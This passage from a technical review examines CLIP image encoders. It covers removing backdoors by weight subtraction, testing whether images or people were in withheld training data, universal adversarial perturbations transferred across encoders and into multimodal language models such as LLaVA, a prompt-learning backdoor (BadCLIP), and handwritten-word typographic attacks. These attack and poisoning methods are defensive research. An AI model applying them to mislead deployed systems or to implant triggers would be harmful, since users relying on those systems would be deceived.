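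These results suggest that a recently learned backdoor is easier to overwrite. However, the ViT-B/32 lost about ten points of accuracy and the CC3M encoders lost less than one, so fine-tuning evidently changed the ViT-B/32 much more. The ViT-L/14 lost about five points, and the noise patch still worked on 58% of images. A fair test would clean both kinds of substitute at several learning rates and compare the backdoor's success rates at the same relative loss of accuracy.

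Abdelraheem and colleagues also developed a method that may depend on the backdoor having come late. They fine-tune the poisoned encoder briefly on 1,500 more triggered pairs, which strengthens the backdoor, and record how the weights change. They then subtract a multiple of that change from the poisoned weights:

cleaned weights = poisoned weights − α × (weights after extra poisoning − poisoned weights)

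The value of α is chosen using a small set of test images. On ViT-B/32, the method lowered the noise patch's success rate from 84.5% to 0.4%, while accuracy fell only from 61.7% to 59.3%. The method needs examples of the trigger, but a program called DECREE can sometimes reconstruct a working substitute. With the reconstructed trigger, the method worked about as well on ViT-B/32, but on ViT-L/14 the attack still succeeded on 15% of images. DECREE could not find a trigger that an attacker had optimised specifically for CLIP.

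Abdelraheem and colleagues conclude that CLIP stores backdoors separately from its ordinary knowledge, so subtraction can remove a backdoor and leave that knowledge in place. Their main experiments support this for backdoors added to encoders that were already trained. A backdoor may be harder to separate when an encoder learns it along with everything else, starting from random weights. Researchers could test this on existing poisoned CC3M encoders, because the calculation needs only the poisoned weights.

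Network size may also matter differently in the two settings. Carlini and Terzis found that larger networks were easier to backdoor when trained from scratch. Singh and colleagues had to use more poison on OpenAI's ViT-L/14 than on its smaller encoders. They poisoned 1% of the data and trained for eight passes, because five passes did not bring both of their attacks above 95% success. They also used larger images for that encoder, so network size may not be the reason.

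Few studies test the same cleaning method on both kinds of substitute. *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, from late 2025, does, but like Bansal and colleagues, it uses 100,000 clean pairs for the CC3M encoder and 250,000 for OpenAI's. Singh and colleagues tried PAR on one encoder trained from scratch on a million pairs. PAR removed the backdoor completely, but the encoder had only 5.9% accuracy. The trigger was noise over the whole image, and PAR had also removed a backdoor with this kind of trigger from OpenAI's weights. Singh and colleagues did not repeat the test with the striped patch, the trigger PAR handled worst.

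None of these studies tests cleaning on an accurate encoder that was poisoned from the start of training. The one poisoned run on LAION-400M contained targeted attacks but no backdoor. A smaller experiment could isolate the effect of timing by training several encoders on CC12M with the same poisoned pairs, shown only in the first, middle or last third of training. If cleaning worked equally well on all of them, the late poisoning of fine-tuned substitutes would matter less.

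## Inferring whether an image was in the withheld data

Photographers and people who appear in photographs may want to know whether OpenAI trained CLIP on their pictures. Because OpenAI withheld the data, they would have to infer this from the vectors that the published encoder produces. Researchers develop tests for membership in the training data on encoders whose data is known. To measure how well a test works, they need images that were in the data and comparable images that were not, and the second group is hard to find.

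### Shadow encoders and EncoderMI

In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) trained a model to recognise how a classifier's predictions on its training records differ from its predictions on other records. They obtained labelled examples of both kinds of prediction by training shadow models, which imitate the classifier but have known training data.

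*EncoderMI* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2021) adapted the idea to image encoders. The method relies on overfitting, in which an encoder fits its training images better than similar new ones. SimCLR directly trains an encoder to give altered copies of an image similar vectors. CLIP does so indirectly, because every altered copy of an image has to match the same caption. In an overfitted encoder, altered copies of a training image should therefore have more similar vectors than altered copies of a new image.

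The test has four steps:

1. The tester splits a set of images into two halves and trains a shadow encoder on one of them.
2. For each image in both halves, a program makes ten altered copies, for example by cropping, flipping or recolouring the image. The shadow encoder turns each copy into a vector.
3. Ten vectors form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs, so each image yields 45 similarities. The tester sorts them and trains a classifier to tell members (images in the training half) from non-members.
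4. The tester computes 45 similarities for the image in question with the target encoder, and the trained classifier labels the image.

A simpler version averages the 45 similarities and compares the result with a threshold θ, which the tester chooses to maximise accuracy on the shadow encoder:

accuracy(θ) = 1 − (members below θ + non-members at or above θ) / all shadow images

If 1,200 members scored below the threshold and 1,500 non-members scored at or above it, the threshold would misclassify 2,700 of the 20,000 shadow images, giving an accuracy of 1 − 2,700/20,000 = 86.5%.

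Liu and colleagues ran their main tests on encoders trained on 10,000 images from CIFAR10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, and used another 10,000 CIFAR10 images as non-members. When the tester knew the kind of training data, the architecture and the training method, the classifier labelled 91.4% of the images correctly. When the tester knew none of these, and so used different images, a different network and a different contrastive method for the shadow encoder, accuracy was 86.2%. Five older methods that they adapted for comparison reached at most 64.5% on the same data. Some did no better than guessing, including one that used the encoder's vector for the image directly. *When Better Features Mean Greater Risks* (2025) reports that the vectors alone can be enough with some contrastive methods, so the best signal seems to depend on the target's training method.

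The two contrastive methods in these tests, MoCo and SimCLR, compare altered copies of an image. The membership signal can vanish when an encoder is trained differently. In *Membership Inference Attack Against Masked Image Modeling*, Li, He and colleagues (2024) tried a version of EncoderMI on encoders that learn by filling in hidden parts of a picture. Its accuracy was between 50.2% and 51.5%, while a test based on how well the picture could be reconstructed from the encoder's output reached 68% to 89%. CLIP's training falls somewhere in between, since it compares images with captions, and Radford and colleagues altered the images only by random cropping. In the EncoderMI experiments, the test became less accurate as the target's training used fewer of the alterations that the tester applied.

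### Why small shadow encoders mislead

Liu and colleagues found that their test was more accurate when the target encoder had fewer training images, because the encoder overfit more, and less accurate when it trained for fewer passes. Their CIFAR10 encoders made 1,600 passes over 10,000 images, while CLIP made 32 passes over 400 million. Both differences should make CLIP's training images harder to identify, so the method would probably fall far short of 86% or 91% on CLIP.

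A shadow encoder trained on a small set can also give the wrong threshold for separating members from non-members. Suppose it gives altered copies of members an average similarity of 0.95 and copies of non-members an average of 0.81, and the tester sets the threshold at 0.88. If the larger target's averages are 0.86 and 0.85, the test would label most images of both kinds as non-members. If they are 0.92 and 0.91, it would label most of them as members. In both cases the target's averages differ slightly between the two groups, but a threshold learned from the shadow encoder doesn't detect the difference.

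The size of the shadow dataset made little difference in the group's experiments, but they varied it only from 5,000 to 25,000 images. This range is too narrow to show whether such a shadow encoder can substitute for one trained on hundreds of millions of pairs.

### The test on OpenAI's CLIP

Liu and colleagues also applied the classifiers from their small shadow encoders to OpenAI's ViT-B/32. They had no access to its training data, so they assembled their own test images. They searched Google for 100 common words, such as "clock" and "bus", and kept ten pictures for each. They called these 1,000 images "potential members", since OpenAI had also collected its data with a list of search terms. For "ground truth non-members", they took 2,000 more search results, resized them and joined them in pairs. They built a second test set from Flickr in the same way.

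Accuracy ranged from 66% to 75% across the two test sets, three kinds of classifier and three shadow datasets. In one of the Google tests, accuracy was 70.0%, precision (the share of images labelled as members that were potential members) was 64.5%, and recall (the share of potential members labelled as members) was 88.8%. The test therefore labelled about 1,377 images as members (888/0.645), of which 888 were among the 1,000 potential members and about 489 were joined images.

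| | Labelled member | Labelled non-member |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 search results | 888 | 112 |
| 1,000 joined images | 489 | 511 |

The test labeled nearly half of the pictures known to be outside OpenAI's training data as "member". A positive result for someone's own photograph would therefore be very weak evidence that the photograph was in that data.

The accuracy figure is hard to interpret even as a rough guide, because nobody knows how many of the search results OpenAI used. If it used 100 of the 1,000, a perfect test would label those 100 as members and the other 900 as non-members. By the study's scoring, that test would be right about 1,100 of 2,000 images, or 55%, which is lower than EncoderMI's score. A perfect test would score 75% only if half the search results had been in the training data.

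The joined images cause a separate problem because each contains two scenes side by side, so one random crop may show mostly a clock and the next mostly a bus. Almost any encoder would give such crops less similar vectors than crops of an ordinary photograph, even if it had been trained on neither image. EncoderMI measures this similarity, so it could tell joined images from ordinary ones without detecting membership. The halves came from the same searches as the potential members, so some may also have been in OpenAI's data as separate images.

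The type of picture seems to affect the measurement. Altered copies of the Google images were more similar on average than copies of the Flickr images, and the test labelled more of the Google images as members. Liu and colleagues conclude that CLIP overfits its training data, but we would expect the same result if the test responded only to the appearance of the pictures. A useful control would be to run the same images through an encoder trained on CC3M, after checking that none of them were in its data. If accuracy stayed near 70%, membership in OpenAI's data could not be the reason.

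### Known members and unsuitable non-members

Membership tests can be checked on encoders trained on public data, because the training images are known. In *Practical Membership Inference Attacks Against Large-Scale Multi-Modal Models*, Ko, Jin and colleagues (2023) tested OpenCLIP encoders trained on LAION-400M and on CC12M. They avoided shadow encoders because of the compute required and compared three tests that need less.

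The first uses the similarity between an image and its caption, which training raises for members. The second also measures how much that similarity falls when a program crops, rotates or otherwise alters the image, since it tends to fall further for members:

score = s(image, caption) + Σₖ [ s(image, caption) − s(altered imageₖ, caption) ]

The third starts with pairs that the tester knows are not members, such as pairs published after the encoder. The tester then selects pairs with unusually high similarity from a larger unlabelled collection, treats them as probable members, and trains a classifier to separate the two groups by their vectors.

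The table gives each test's AUC for telling members from non-members, where guessing would score 50%. The figure in brackets is the share of members the test finds when it wrongly labels 1% of non-members as members. All figures are percentages.

| Encoder | Similarity | With altered copies | With known non-members |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M, ViT-B/32 | 74.6 (7.2) | 76.3 (9.4) | 92.0 (72.1) |
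| LAION-400M, ViT-L/14 | 78.8 (4.9) | 79.5 (8.4) | 94.1 (76.1) |
| CC12M, ResNet-50 | 66.5 (2.2) | 74.5 (9.5) | 79.5 (37.2) |
| CC12M, ViT-B/32 | 69.6 (4.0) | 70.5 (7.8) | 79.3 (33.1) |

The numbers in brackets measure how well each test works when false accusations are rare, so they are more useful to someone who wants to accuse a company of using a particular picture. By that measure, only the third test looks strong.

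Ko and colleagues drew non-members from different collections than members. For the LAION encoders, the members came from LAION and the non-members from CC3M, CC12M and COCO. The known non-members used to train the classifier came from the same three collections as those used to test it, so the classifier could separate members from non-members by learning what images from each collection look like.

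LAION's similarity filter, which the other collections lacked, gives even the simplest test an advantage. An encoder trained on none of these collections would probably also give LAION's pairs higher similarity scores on average. This could explain why the tests worked better on the LAION encoders than on those trained on CC12M. If the tests mainly detected overfitting, we would expect the opposite, because CC12M has only about a thirtieth as many pairs.

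Ko and colleagues defend collecting non-members from elsewhere partly on the grounds that a real tester would have to do the same. They add that OpenCLIP encoders trained on only part of LAION performed much worse and would be a less interesting target. Both points are fair, but a photographer who wants to know whether OpenAI used a particular picture needs a test that can distinguish it from similar pictures that OpenAI did not use. A random split of CC12M would have measured that ability better. Ko and colleagues could have held out some pairs, since they trained two of the CC12M encoders themselves.

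### Tests that never query the model

One way to check whether non-members are suitable is to try to separate them from members without using the model. Such a blind test cannot detect membership, so if it succeeds, the two sets of data must differ in some other way. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) ran blind tests on eight published benchmarks in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*. On all eight, the blind tests did better than the best reported test that queried a model.

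The benchmark closest to CLIP is LAION-MI, from *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models*. Its non-members come from LAION's captions in other languages. To match them closely to the members, these captions were machine-translated into English, and a subset was selected that was hard to distinguish from the members on average. Das and colleagues looked for rare clues instead. A special space character appeared in 0.3% of the members' captions and in none of the non-members', because the translation program never produces it. Stray Cyrillic letters were also more common among members. By combining such clues, they found 8.9% of members while wrongly accepting 1% of non-members, compared with 2.5% for the best test that used the image generator.

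Differences in date can be even more revealing. In a benchmark of scientific papers from two consecutive months, papers from the later month were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4" or the name of a conference template. Pictures published after CLIP's release were certainly not in its training data, but they can also be distinguished by date, because their captions may mention new events and products and the photographs may come from newer cameras.

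*Image Corruption-Inspired Membership Inference Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) tries to detect images used to train LLaVA-1.5, a model built around a CLIP encoder that was frozen during that training. The test worked slightly better on vectors taken directly from the CLIP encoder, even though the encoder could not have learned anything from LLaVA's data. The paper suggests that the images may also have been in CLIP's original training data. A simpler possibility is that LLaVA's training images look different from the non-members, in which case the test may be separating the two groups without detecting membership.

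Das and colleagues recommend testing on encoders from DataComp, because its smaller pools are random samples of the largest one. The pool of 128 million pairs contains 1% of the largest, so the other 99% can supply non-members from the same distribution. Most DataComp encoders were trained on only a filtered part of their pool, but the tester can apply the same filter to the non-members. The tester should also download members and non-members at the same time, or the members may include images that have since disappeared from the web.

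Some newer studies check for such differences before they report a result. *When Routing Reveals Membership* (2026), which concerns language models, first confirms that the text alone does not reveal membership. Image tests need this check on both the pictures and the captions, since a caption classifier could not detect that two photographs had been joined together.

### Testing for a person instead of a picture

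*Does CLIP Know My Face?* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues, 2022) tests whether the training data contained named photographs of a particular person. The test uses up to 30 photographs of the person and a list of 1,000 names that includes the right one. For each of 21 phrases, such as "a photo of" followed by a name, the encoder matches each photograph to one of the names, and the name chosen for the most photographs wins. If the right name wins for at least one phrase, the person is inferred to have been in the data.

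On three OpenCLIP encoders trained on LAION-400M, the test found at least 69% of the 144 people who were in the data, each of whom appeared fewer than 300 times. It made no false identifications, but Hintersdorf and colleagues could find only eight suitable people outside LAION to test it on, so the actual false-positive rate could be as high as 37%.

They therefore trained 18 encoders on CC3M, whose captions contain no personal names, after adding named photographs of 100 actors and leaving out another 100. With 75 photographs per actor in the training data, the test identified more than 95% of the included actors and wrongly flagged fewer than 1.8% of the others as included. It identified about two-thirds of the included actors when each had ten training photographs, and 24.9% when each had one, on the ViT-B/32. They did not assign the actors to the two groups entirely at random, but the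 same actors appear in each comparison, so differences between the groups cannot easily explain why the detection rate rose steadily with the number of photographs. That rise is good evidence that the test responds to the training data.

Hintersdorf and colleagues argue that chance errors are extremely unlikely, because an encoder guessing among 1,000 names would have to pick the correct one for photograph after photograph. But the guesses are not independent, because all the photographs show the same face. The names are also not equally likely, because an encoder can associate a name with a sex, an age or a country. It could identify a German actor who was never in the data if all the other names on the list were American. The other names should therefore resemble the real one, since the result depends on the list of options, as it does in zero-shot classification.

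Cheng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference for Contrastive Pre-training Models with Text-only PII Queries*, try to infer membership from a person's name, without photographs. Their program starts from random noise and adjusts it until its image vector is as close as possible to the name's text vector. It repeats this 100 times and measures how close the results come to the name and how much they differ from one another. It classifies a name as a member if its results are closer and more consistent than those for meaningless strings.

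The test was 91.7% accurate with one training photograph per person and 90.3% accurate with 75, on ResNet-50 encoders trained on CC3M plus photographs of 100 people, with another 100 people as non-members. The lack of improvement is odd, because the same increase in photographs raised the detection rate in the earlier study from about a quarter to more than 95%. Cheng and colleagues take the result as a sign that even one photograph leaves a detectable trace. It could also mean that the two groups of names differ in some way unrelated to training. Running the test on an encoder trained without any of the 200 people would settle the question.

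On a ViT-B/32, the accuracy with one photograph was only 68.4%, and the listed precision and recall imply that about 26 of the 100 non-members were labelled as members. This is discouraging for using the method on OpenAI's vision transformers. Cheng and colleagues also re-tested the method of Hintersdorf and colleagues on ResNet-50, with three photographs instead of 30. They list an accuracy of 68%, but the precision and recall they list would give about 61% with equal numbers of members and non-members, so their comparison with older methods needs some caution.

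### What a test can support when the data stays closed

Outsiders can estimate how often a membership test wrongly labels an image as part of a closed encoder's training data by running the test on pictures taken after the encoder's release. They cannot reliably measure how often it correctly identifies training images, because they have no confirmed examples. For OpenAI's CLIP, images in YFCC15M are probably the best candidates, since OpenAI named YFCC100M as a source, and they would at least be better than Google search results.

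Even a low error rate on new pictures does not prove that an image was in the withheld data. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, point out that an accuser has to show how the test would have come out if the developer had not used the image. Showing this would require the same encoder trained without it. A substitute can be trained from scratch both with and without an image, but the comparison applies only to the substitute's own data and training recipe.

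Several proposed kinds of evidence avoid the problem, including one that uses specially prepared items called canaries. For example, a photographer could write 1,000 captions for a picture that differ only in a random serial number, and publish one of them chosen by lot. An encoder that never trained on the published caption would have a one in 1,000 chance of placing it closest to the picture. Calculating this probability requires no access to the training data and no retraining. The canary has to be online before the developer collects the data, so it is too late to use this method on OpenAI's CLIP, but it could work for future encoders.

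The face test is similar but uses names instead of serial numbers. If the alternative names suggest the same sex, age and origin as the right one, and the encoder repeatedly picks the right one, that is fairly strong evidence that it learned to link the face and the name from its training data. Hintersdorf and colleagues also validated the test on encoders with the same architectures as OpenAI's and about as many training pairs, so their results are more applicable to CLIP than EncoderMI's results on CIFAR10. A positive result would still not show which photographs OpenAI used.

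Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that membership inference tests often label close neighbours of a training image as members too. A popular photograph may exist on the web in many sizes and crops, alongside others from the same event. A positive result is therefore at most evidence that the withheld data contained the image or a very similar one.

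The strength of that claim also depends on how likely membership was before the test. Suppose a test validated on a random split flags 10% of members and 1% of non-members. If a photographer checks 10,000 pictures and OpenAI used 100 of them, the test would flag about ten members and 99 non-members, so only 9% of the flagged pictures would be members. If OpenAI used half of the pictures, that figure would be 91%, but the photographer doesn't know how many OpenAI used.

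Combining results from many pictures can help. *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) notes that large datasets and few passes leave only a weak signal for each item, which is one reason some researchers test whole collections. A test that labels 52% of members and 50% of non-members as members is almost useless for one picture. For 10,000 independent pictures, the expected number labelled as members would be 5,200 if all were members and 5,000 if none were, a difference of four standard deviations. But if the photographer's style alone raised the rate by two percentage points, the difference would be the same, so the choice of non-members matters even more when testing a whole collection.

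A negative result is much weaker evidence than a positive one. On the ViT-L/14, the face test missed about two in five people with 25 to 50 pictures in LAION-400M, so OpenAI's data could easily include people its encoder fails to name.

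## Repeating an attack on encoders with different training data

To find out whether a weakness of OpenAI's CLIP also occurs in encoders with other training data, a researcher can sometimes run the same attack on several released encoders, some trained on withheld data and others on public data, instead of training a substitute. *X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) counted more than 4,000 public CLIP models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Comparing released encoders suits attacks on finished encoders, but not tests of poisoned pretraining data.

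An attacker can recompute the attack for each encoder or test whether a single perturbation transfers between them. If the recomputed attacks work on every encoder, the method is general. It is a stronger finding if one perturbation works on all of them, because that means the encoders share a weakness.

### What such a comparison can isolate

An attack that works on many encoders trained on unrelated data is unlikely to depend on something peculiar to one dataset. If the results differ between encoders, the cause is harder to find because released encoders usually differ in more than their training data.

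*XSPA* (2026) tests an attack that alters pixels along an X shape. On 1,000 COCO images, the attack succeeded 79% of the time against OpenAI's ViT-L/14, 62% against an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, 53% against MetaCLIP's ViT-L/14 and 29% against a much larger EVA-CLIP encoder. Only the OpenAI and MetaCLIP encoders have the same architecture. The attack's success rates against these two differed by 26 points on COCO but by little more than one point on ImageNet, where it nearly always succeeded against both.

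*Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) used the same four types of encoder to test a printed patch for infrared cameras. Patches computed on OpenAI's encoder had average success rates of 31% to 51% across victims, and those computed on MetaCLIP's had 13% to 28%. The paper suggests that training data, network size and adaptation to infrared images all contribute, but the comparison cannot separate their effects.

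The surrogate's architecture alone can make a large difference to how well an attack works. Huang and colleagues tested an earlier attack, C-PGC, on nine encoders, using its developers' code. The victims lost 24% of their accuracy on average when the perturbation was computed on OpenAI's ResNet-101, and 52% when it was computed on OpenAI's ViT-B/16. Both surrogates were trained on OpenAI's data, so the training data cannot explain the difference.

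*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) offers a better comparison because it keeps the network fixed. It tests four ViT-L/14 encoders, none of them trained on OpenAI's data. The encoder trained on DFN was more robust than the two MetaCLIP encoders to changes in hue and brightness, but less robust when large parts of the image were covered. Comparing the two MetaCLIP encoders comes closest to isolating the effect of dataset size, since both datasets follow the same selection rule. Going from 400 million to 2.5 billion pairs brought little benefit, and with some masks the encoder trained on less data did better.

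### One perturbation for many encoders

X-Transfer, developed by the same group as the detector for isolated images, looks for a single perturbation that works on any image and any encoder. It adds the same pattern δ to every image x and adjusts the pattern to minimise

average over images and surrogates of sim( fᵢ(x + δ), fᵢ(x) )

where fᵢ is the image network of surrogate i and sim is the similarity of the two vectors. No colour value may change by more than 12 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, which is just under 5% of the range.

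Huang and colleagues assembled pools of 16, 32 and 64 surrogates. Using every encoder at every step would be expensive, so the program picks 4, 8 or 16 of them, respectively. It chooses those with the highest values of

Rᵢ + √(2 ln n / nᵢ)

Here Rᵢ is a running average of the similarity for surrogate i, nᵢ is how many times the program has chosen it, and n is the total number of choices. The first term favours surrogates that the pattern does not yet mislead, and the second favours those that the program has rarely tried. Suppose n is 1,000. A surrogate with R = 0.4 that the program has chosen 100 times scores 0.4 + 0.37 = 0.77. One with R = 0.2 that it has chosen 25 times scores 0.2 + 0.74 = 0.94, so it comes first.

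This selection rule matters less than having a pool of surrogates. The attack's success rate was 48.4% with a single surrogate, 66.9% with random choice from a pool of 16, and 69.2% with the rule. Random choice from the pool therefore accounts for about nine-tenths of the improvement.

The success rate here is the share of a victim's normal accuracy that the attack removes. If accuracy falls from 80% to 20%, the success rate is 75%. The table gives averages over nine victims, in per cent.

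| Surrogates | Eight tests | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Car models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.4 | 72.7 | 31.2 | 26.3 |
| 16 | 69.2 | 86.6 | 56.0 | 52.1 |
| 32 | 73.6 | 86.9 | 62.8 | 60.0 |
| 64 | 75.6 | 87.6 | 63.4 | 64.6 |

CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so an encoder that guesses at random is right 10% of the time. If its normal accuracy is 90%, an attack that reduces it to guessing has a success rate of 89%. The CIFAR-10 results are therefore close to the maximum, and tests with more classes show the effect of the larger pools better.

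Huang and colleagues report even steeper gains for two other kinds of perturbation. An adversarial patch had a success rate of 50% with 16 surrogates and 96% with 64, but they relaxed the penalty on the patch's size as the pool grew, so part of that gain may come from larger patches. The results in the table are easier to interpret because the limit of 12/255 stayed the same for all three pools.

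### Which data the encoders had learned from

Five of the nine victims are OpenAI's. The other four all have close relatives in the pool of 64:

| Victim | Training data | Relatives in the pool of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ResNet-50, ResNet-101, ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's, withheld | None trained on this data |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | WebLI, withheld | A larger SigLIP encoder trained on WebLI |
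| EVA-CLIP E/14 | LAION-2B, public | The "plus" version, also trained on LAION-2B |
| CLIPA ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B, public | A smaller and a larger CLIPA encoder trained on the same data |
| MetaCLIP ViT-bigG/14 | MetaCLIP's 2.5 billion pairs, selection code public | Four smaller encoders trained on the same data |

Huang and colleagues accurately call the evaluation strictly black-box, because no victim is itself in the pool. However, a perturbation that misleads one SigLIP encoder is more likely to mislead another. The test is more demanding for OpenAI's encoders, but the surrogates are still not fully separate from them. Two of the 64 surrogates were trained on YFCC15M, which probably shares images with OpenAI's data, and another 28 were trained on LAION's data, which was filtered using OpenAI's encoder.

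The paper plots the success rate for each victim but tabulates only the averages over all nine. Because no encoder can lose more than 100% of its accuracy, these averages still set a minimum for the average loss in each group. With 64 surrogates, the nine success rates add up to 9 × 75.6 = 680 points. If the other four victims had lost all their accuracy, OpenAI's five would have lost an average of (680 − 400)/5 = 56%. If OpenAI's five had lost all theirs, the other four would have lost an average of 45%. The perturbation therefore did substantial damage in both groups, although the averages do not show which group lost more accuracy.

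The pool of 16 is a cleaner test because it contains no encoder trained on WebLI or MetaCLIP data, so seven of the nine victims have training data that no surrogate used. By the same calculation, these seven lost an average of at least (9 × 69.2 − 200)/7 = 60%. Surrogates trained on the same data may have helped with the other two victims, but they cannot explain most of the result.

Huang and colleagues also tried the perturbations on four multimodal language models. This allows a direct comparison by encoder, here averaged over two captioning tests and two question-answering tests:

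| Model | Image encoder | 16 surrogates | 64 surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo-3B | OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 33% | 43% |
| LLaVA-7B | OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 24% | 32% |
| MiniGPT-4 | EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 16% | 19% |
| BLIP-2 | EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 45% | 59% |

With 64 surrogates, the average is 37% for the two models with OpenAI's encoder and 39% for the two with EVA-CLIP's. MiniGPT-4 and BLIP-2 differ by 40 points, although both use the same type of image encoder. The language model, its link to the encoder and the image resolution evidently matter a lot, so four systems are too few to measure the effect of the encoder's training data.

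Training can also remove much of the shared weakness. Huang and colleagues tested the perturbation on two CLIP encoders that other researchers had fine-tuned on perturbed images, and it reduced their accuracy by only 13% and 7%. Adversarial patches still reduced the accuracy of both encoders by about 96%, so the fine-tuning protected them only against perturbations like those it used.

Some evidence suggests that training data shapes the perturbations themselves. Most of them look like buildings mixed with nonsense text. When Huang and colleagues used four encoders fine-tuned on satellite images as surrogates, the perturbations looked like satellite images instead, whether they were optimised on satellite images or on ImageNet. But the team judged this by eye and did not report how well the new perturbations worked on other encoders.

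### BadCLIP and prompt learning

Bai, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *BadCLIP*, repeated an attack on a smaller scale. They studied prompt learning, which adapts CLIP to a task without changing its weights. It replaces the fixed phrase in front of each class name, such as "a photo of a", with a few trained vectors. The attack assumes that the user gets these vectors from a dishonest supplier, who trains a faint noise trigger together with a small network that produces the vectors from each image. Adding the trigger to an image changes both the image's vector and the class descriptions. The backdoor is in the added network, so it doesn't depend on poisoned pretraining data.

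Bai and colleagues developed the attack on OpenAI's ViT-B/16, using 16 training images per class. Averaged over 11 datasets, it succeeded on 99.5% of images from the classes used in training and 99.0% of images from other classes. When the learned vectors stayed the same for every image, its success rate on other classes was 2.2%.

Bai and colleagues then ran the attack on two OpenCLIP encoders trained on LAION data, using UCF101, a dataset of human actions. The success rates were 98.8% and 99.9%, compared with 99.6% for OpenAI's encoder, so the method does not depend on OpenAI's data. However, they trained a new trigger for each encoder, with full access to its weights, so the experiment does not show that a trigger made for one encoder works on another. The encoders also differed in more than training data, since one LAION encoder had a pretrained language model as its text network and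 the other was much larger than OpenAI's. With success rates this close to 100%, any influence of the training data would probably be hard to detect.

### Misreading text in images

Some weaknesses differ considerably between encoders. CLIP-style encoders can mistake an object for something else because of a word written next to it. In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) photographed objects beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, such as a clock beside the word "taxi". For each of the 1,162 pictures, the encoder had to choose between the object's name and the written word. When the researchers covered the writing, nearly all the full-size encoders chose correctly at least 96% of the time.

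Their full results for 99 encoders allow a comparison in which little changes except the training data. The encoders in the next table all learned from about 400 million pairs, with nearly the same recipe for each network. The figures show how often each encoder chose the object when the word was visible.

| Image network | OpenAI's data | MetaCLIP, 400 million | LAION-400M |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 60.8% | 77.0% | 63.5% |
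| ViT-B/16 | 39.7% | 58.7% | 68.9% |
| ViT-L/14 | 40.1% | 57.7% | 66.8% |

OpenAI's ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 chose the written word more often than the object. The LAION encoders were right 27 to 29 points more often. With 1,162 pictures, each figure has a margin of error of about three points, so the choice of pictures cannot explain these gaps. The gap nearly disappears for ViT-B/32, and a researcher who compared only those encoders would conclude that LAION-400M reproduces the weakness almost exactly. MetaCLIP imitates OpenAI's data selection rule, but its encoders are still 16 to 19 points better than OpenAI's, so something else about OpenAI's data or training probably contributes.

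Westerhoff and colleagues also compare encoders trained on different selections from DataComp's unfiltered pools. Some of those selections used an OpenAI encoder as the filter. Within each row of the next table, the network and recipe are the same:

| Image network and samples seen | Unfiltered | Filter modelled on LAION's | Filter using OpenAI's ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, 128 million | 89.8% | 90.4% | 90.7% |
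| ViT-B/16, about 1 billion | 88.7% | 79.2% | 71.2% |
| ViT-L/14, 13 billion | 74.7% | 74.9% | 57.6% |

In the two larger runs, filtering with OpenAI's ViT-L/14 lowered accuracy by about 17 points. Westerhoff and colleagues suggest that encoders trained on the filtered data inherit the weakness of the encoder used as the filter. That is plausible, but filtering also makes training more effective, and an encoder must learn to read before words can mislead it. The encoders in the first row had so little training that the words barely affected them, with or without a filter. A high score on this test can therefore mean either that an encoder resists misleading text or that it cannot read.

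### Training with and without text in the images

Lin, He and colleagues (2023) provide more direct evidence about the cause in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*. They ran text-recognition software on nearly two billion LAION-2B images and found text in 55% of them. In a third of all the images, the caption contained at least one word that appeared in the picture. An encoder can match such a pair by reading the word, without recognising anything else in the picture.

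OpenAI's encoder probably helped these pairs get into LAION. When Lin and colleagues erased the text from images, the average similarity to the caption, measured with OpenAI's ViT-B/32, fell from 0.336 to 0.297. Erasing random areas of similar shape lowered it only to 0.326. The text therefore added about 0.03, which could lift a pair from 0.27 to 0.30, past LAION's threshold of 0.28. In CC12M, whose makers did not filter with CLIP, only 37% of the images contain text.

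To test the effect on training, Lin and colleagues took samples of LAION-2B and trained encoders from scratch with the same recipe. With 12 million pairs and a ViT-B image network, the encoder trained on a random sample reached 31.4% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 37.0% for the one trained on images without text and 12.9% for the one trained only on images with text. The encoders trained only on images with text also responded most strongly to written words. Since they changed only which pairs they selected, this is good evidence that training data affects how strongly an encoder responds to text.

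Lin and colleagues measured this response in released encoders by computing the similarity between an image of a word on a blank background and the same word as a caption. The average was 0.317 for OpenAI's encoder and 0.368 for one trained on LAION-2B, and they conclude that the LAION encoder is more biased towards text. *SCAM* suggests the opposite, because among its ViT-B/32 encoders, the one trained on LAION-2B chose the object 74.7% of the time, compared with 60.8% for OpenAI's.

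*SCAM* is the more relevant test of whether text causes misclassification. Lin and colleagues' test uses a word on a blank background, so an encoder can score high on it and still give an object more weight than the word when both are present. Raw similarities are also hard to compare across encoders, because one encoder may give all matching pairs higher values than another.

Using a less susceptible encoder does not necessarily make the whole system less susceptible. Westerhoff and colleagues trained a version of LLaVA with an encoder trained on DataComp-1B. That encoder chose the object 74.8% of the time, compared with 33.9% for the OpenAI encoder it replaced. The new LLaVA did no better than the original on the sticky-note pictures and performed worse overall.

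### Shared and differing weaknesses

The transfer results and the text results are compatible. X-Transfer searches for a pattern that misleads dozens of encoders at once, so it favours weaknesses they share and discards those only a few have. The sticky notes are the same for every encoder, and nobody adjusted them to work on all encoders, so differences between encoders remain visible.

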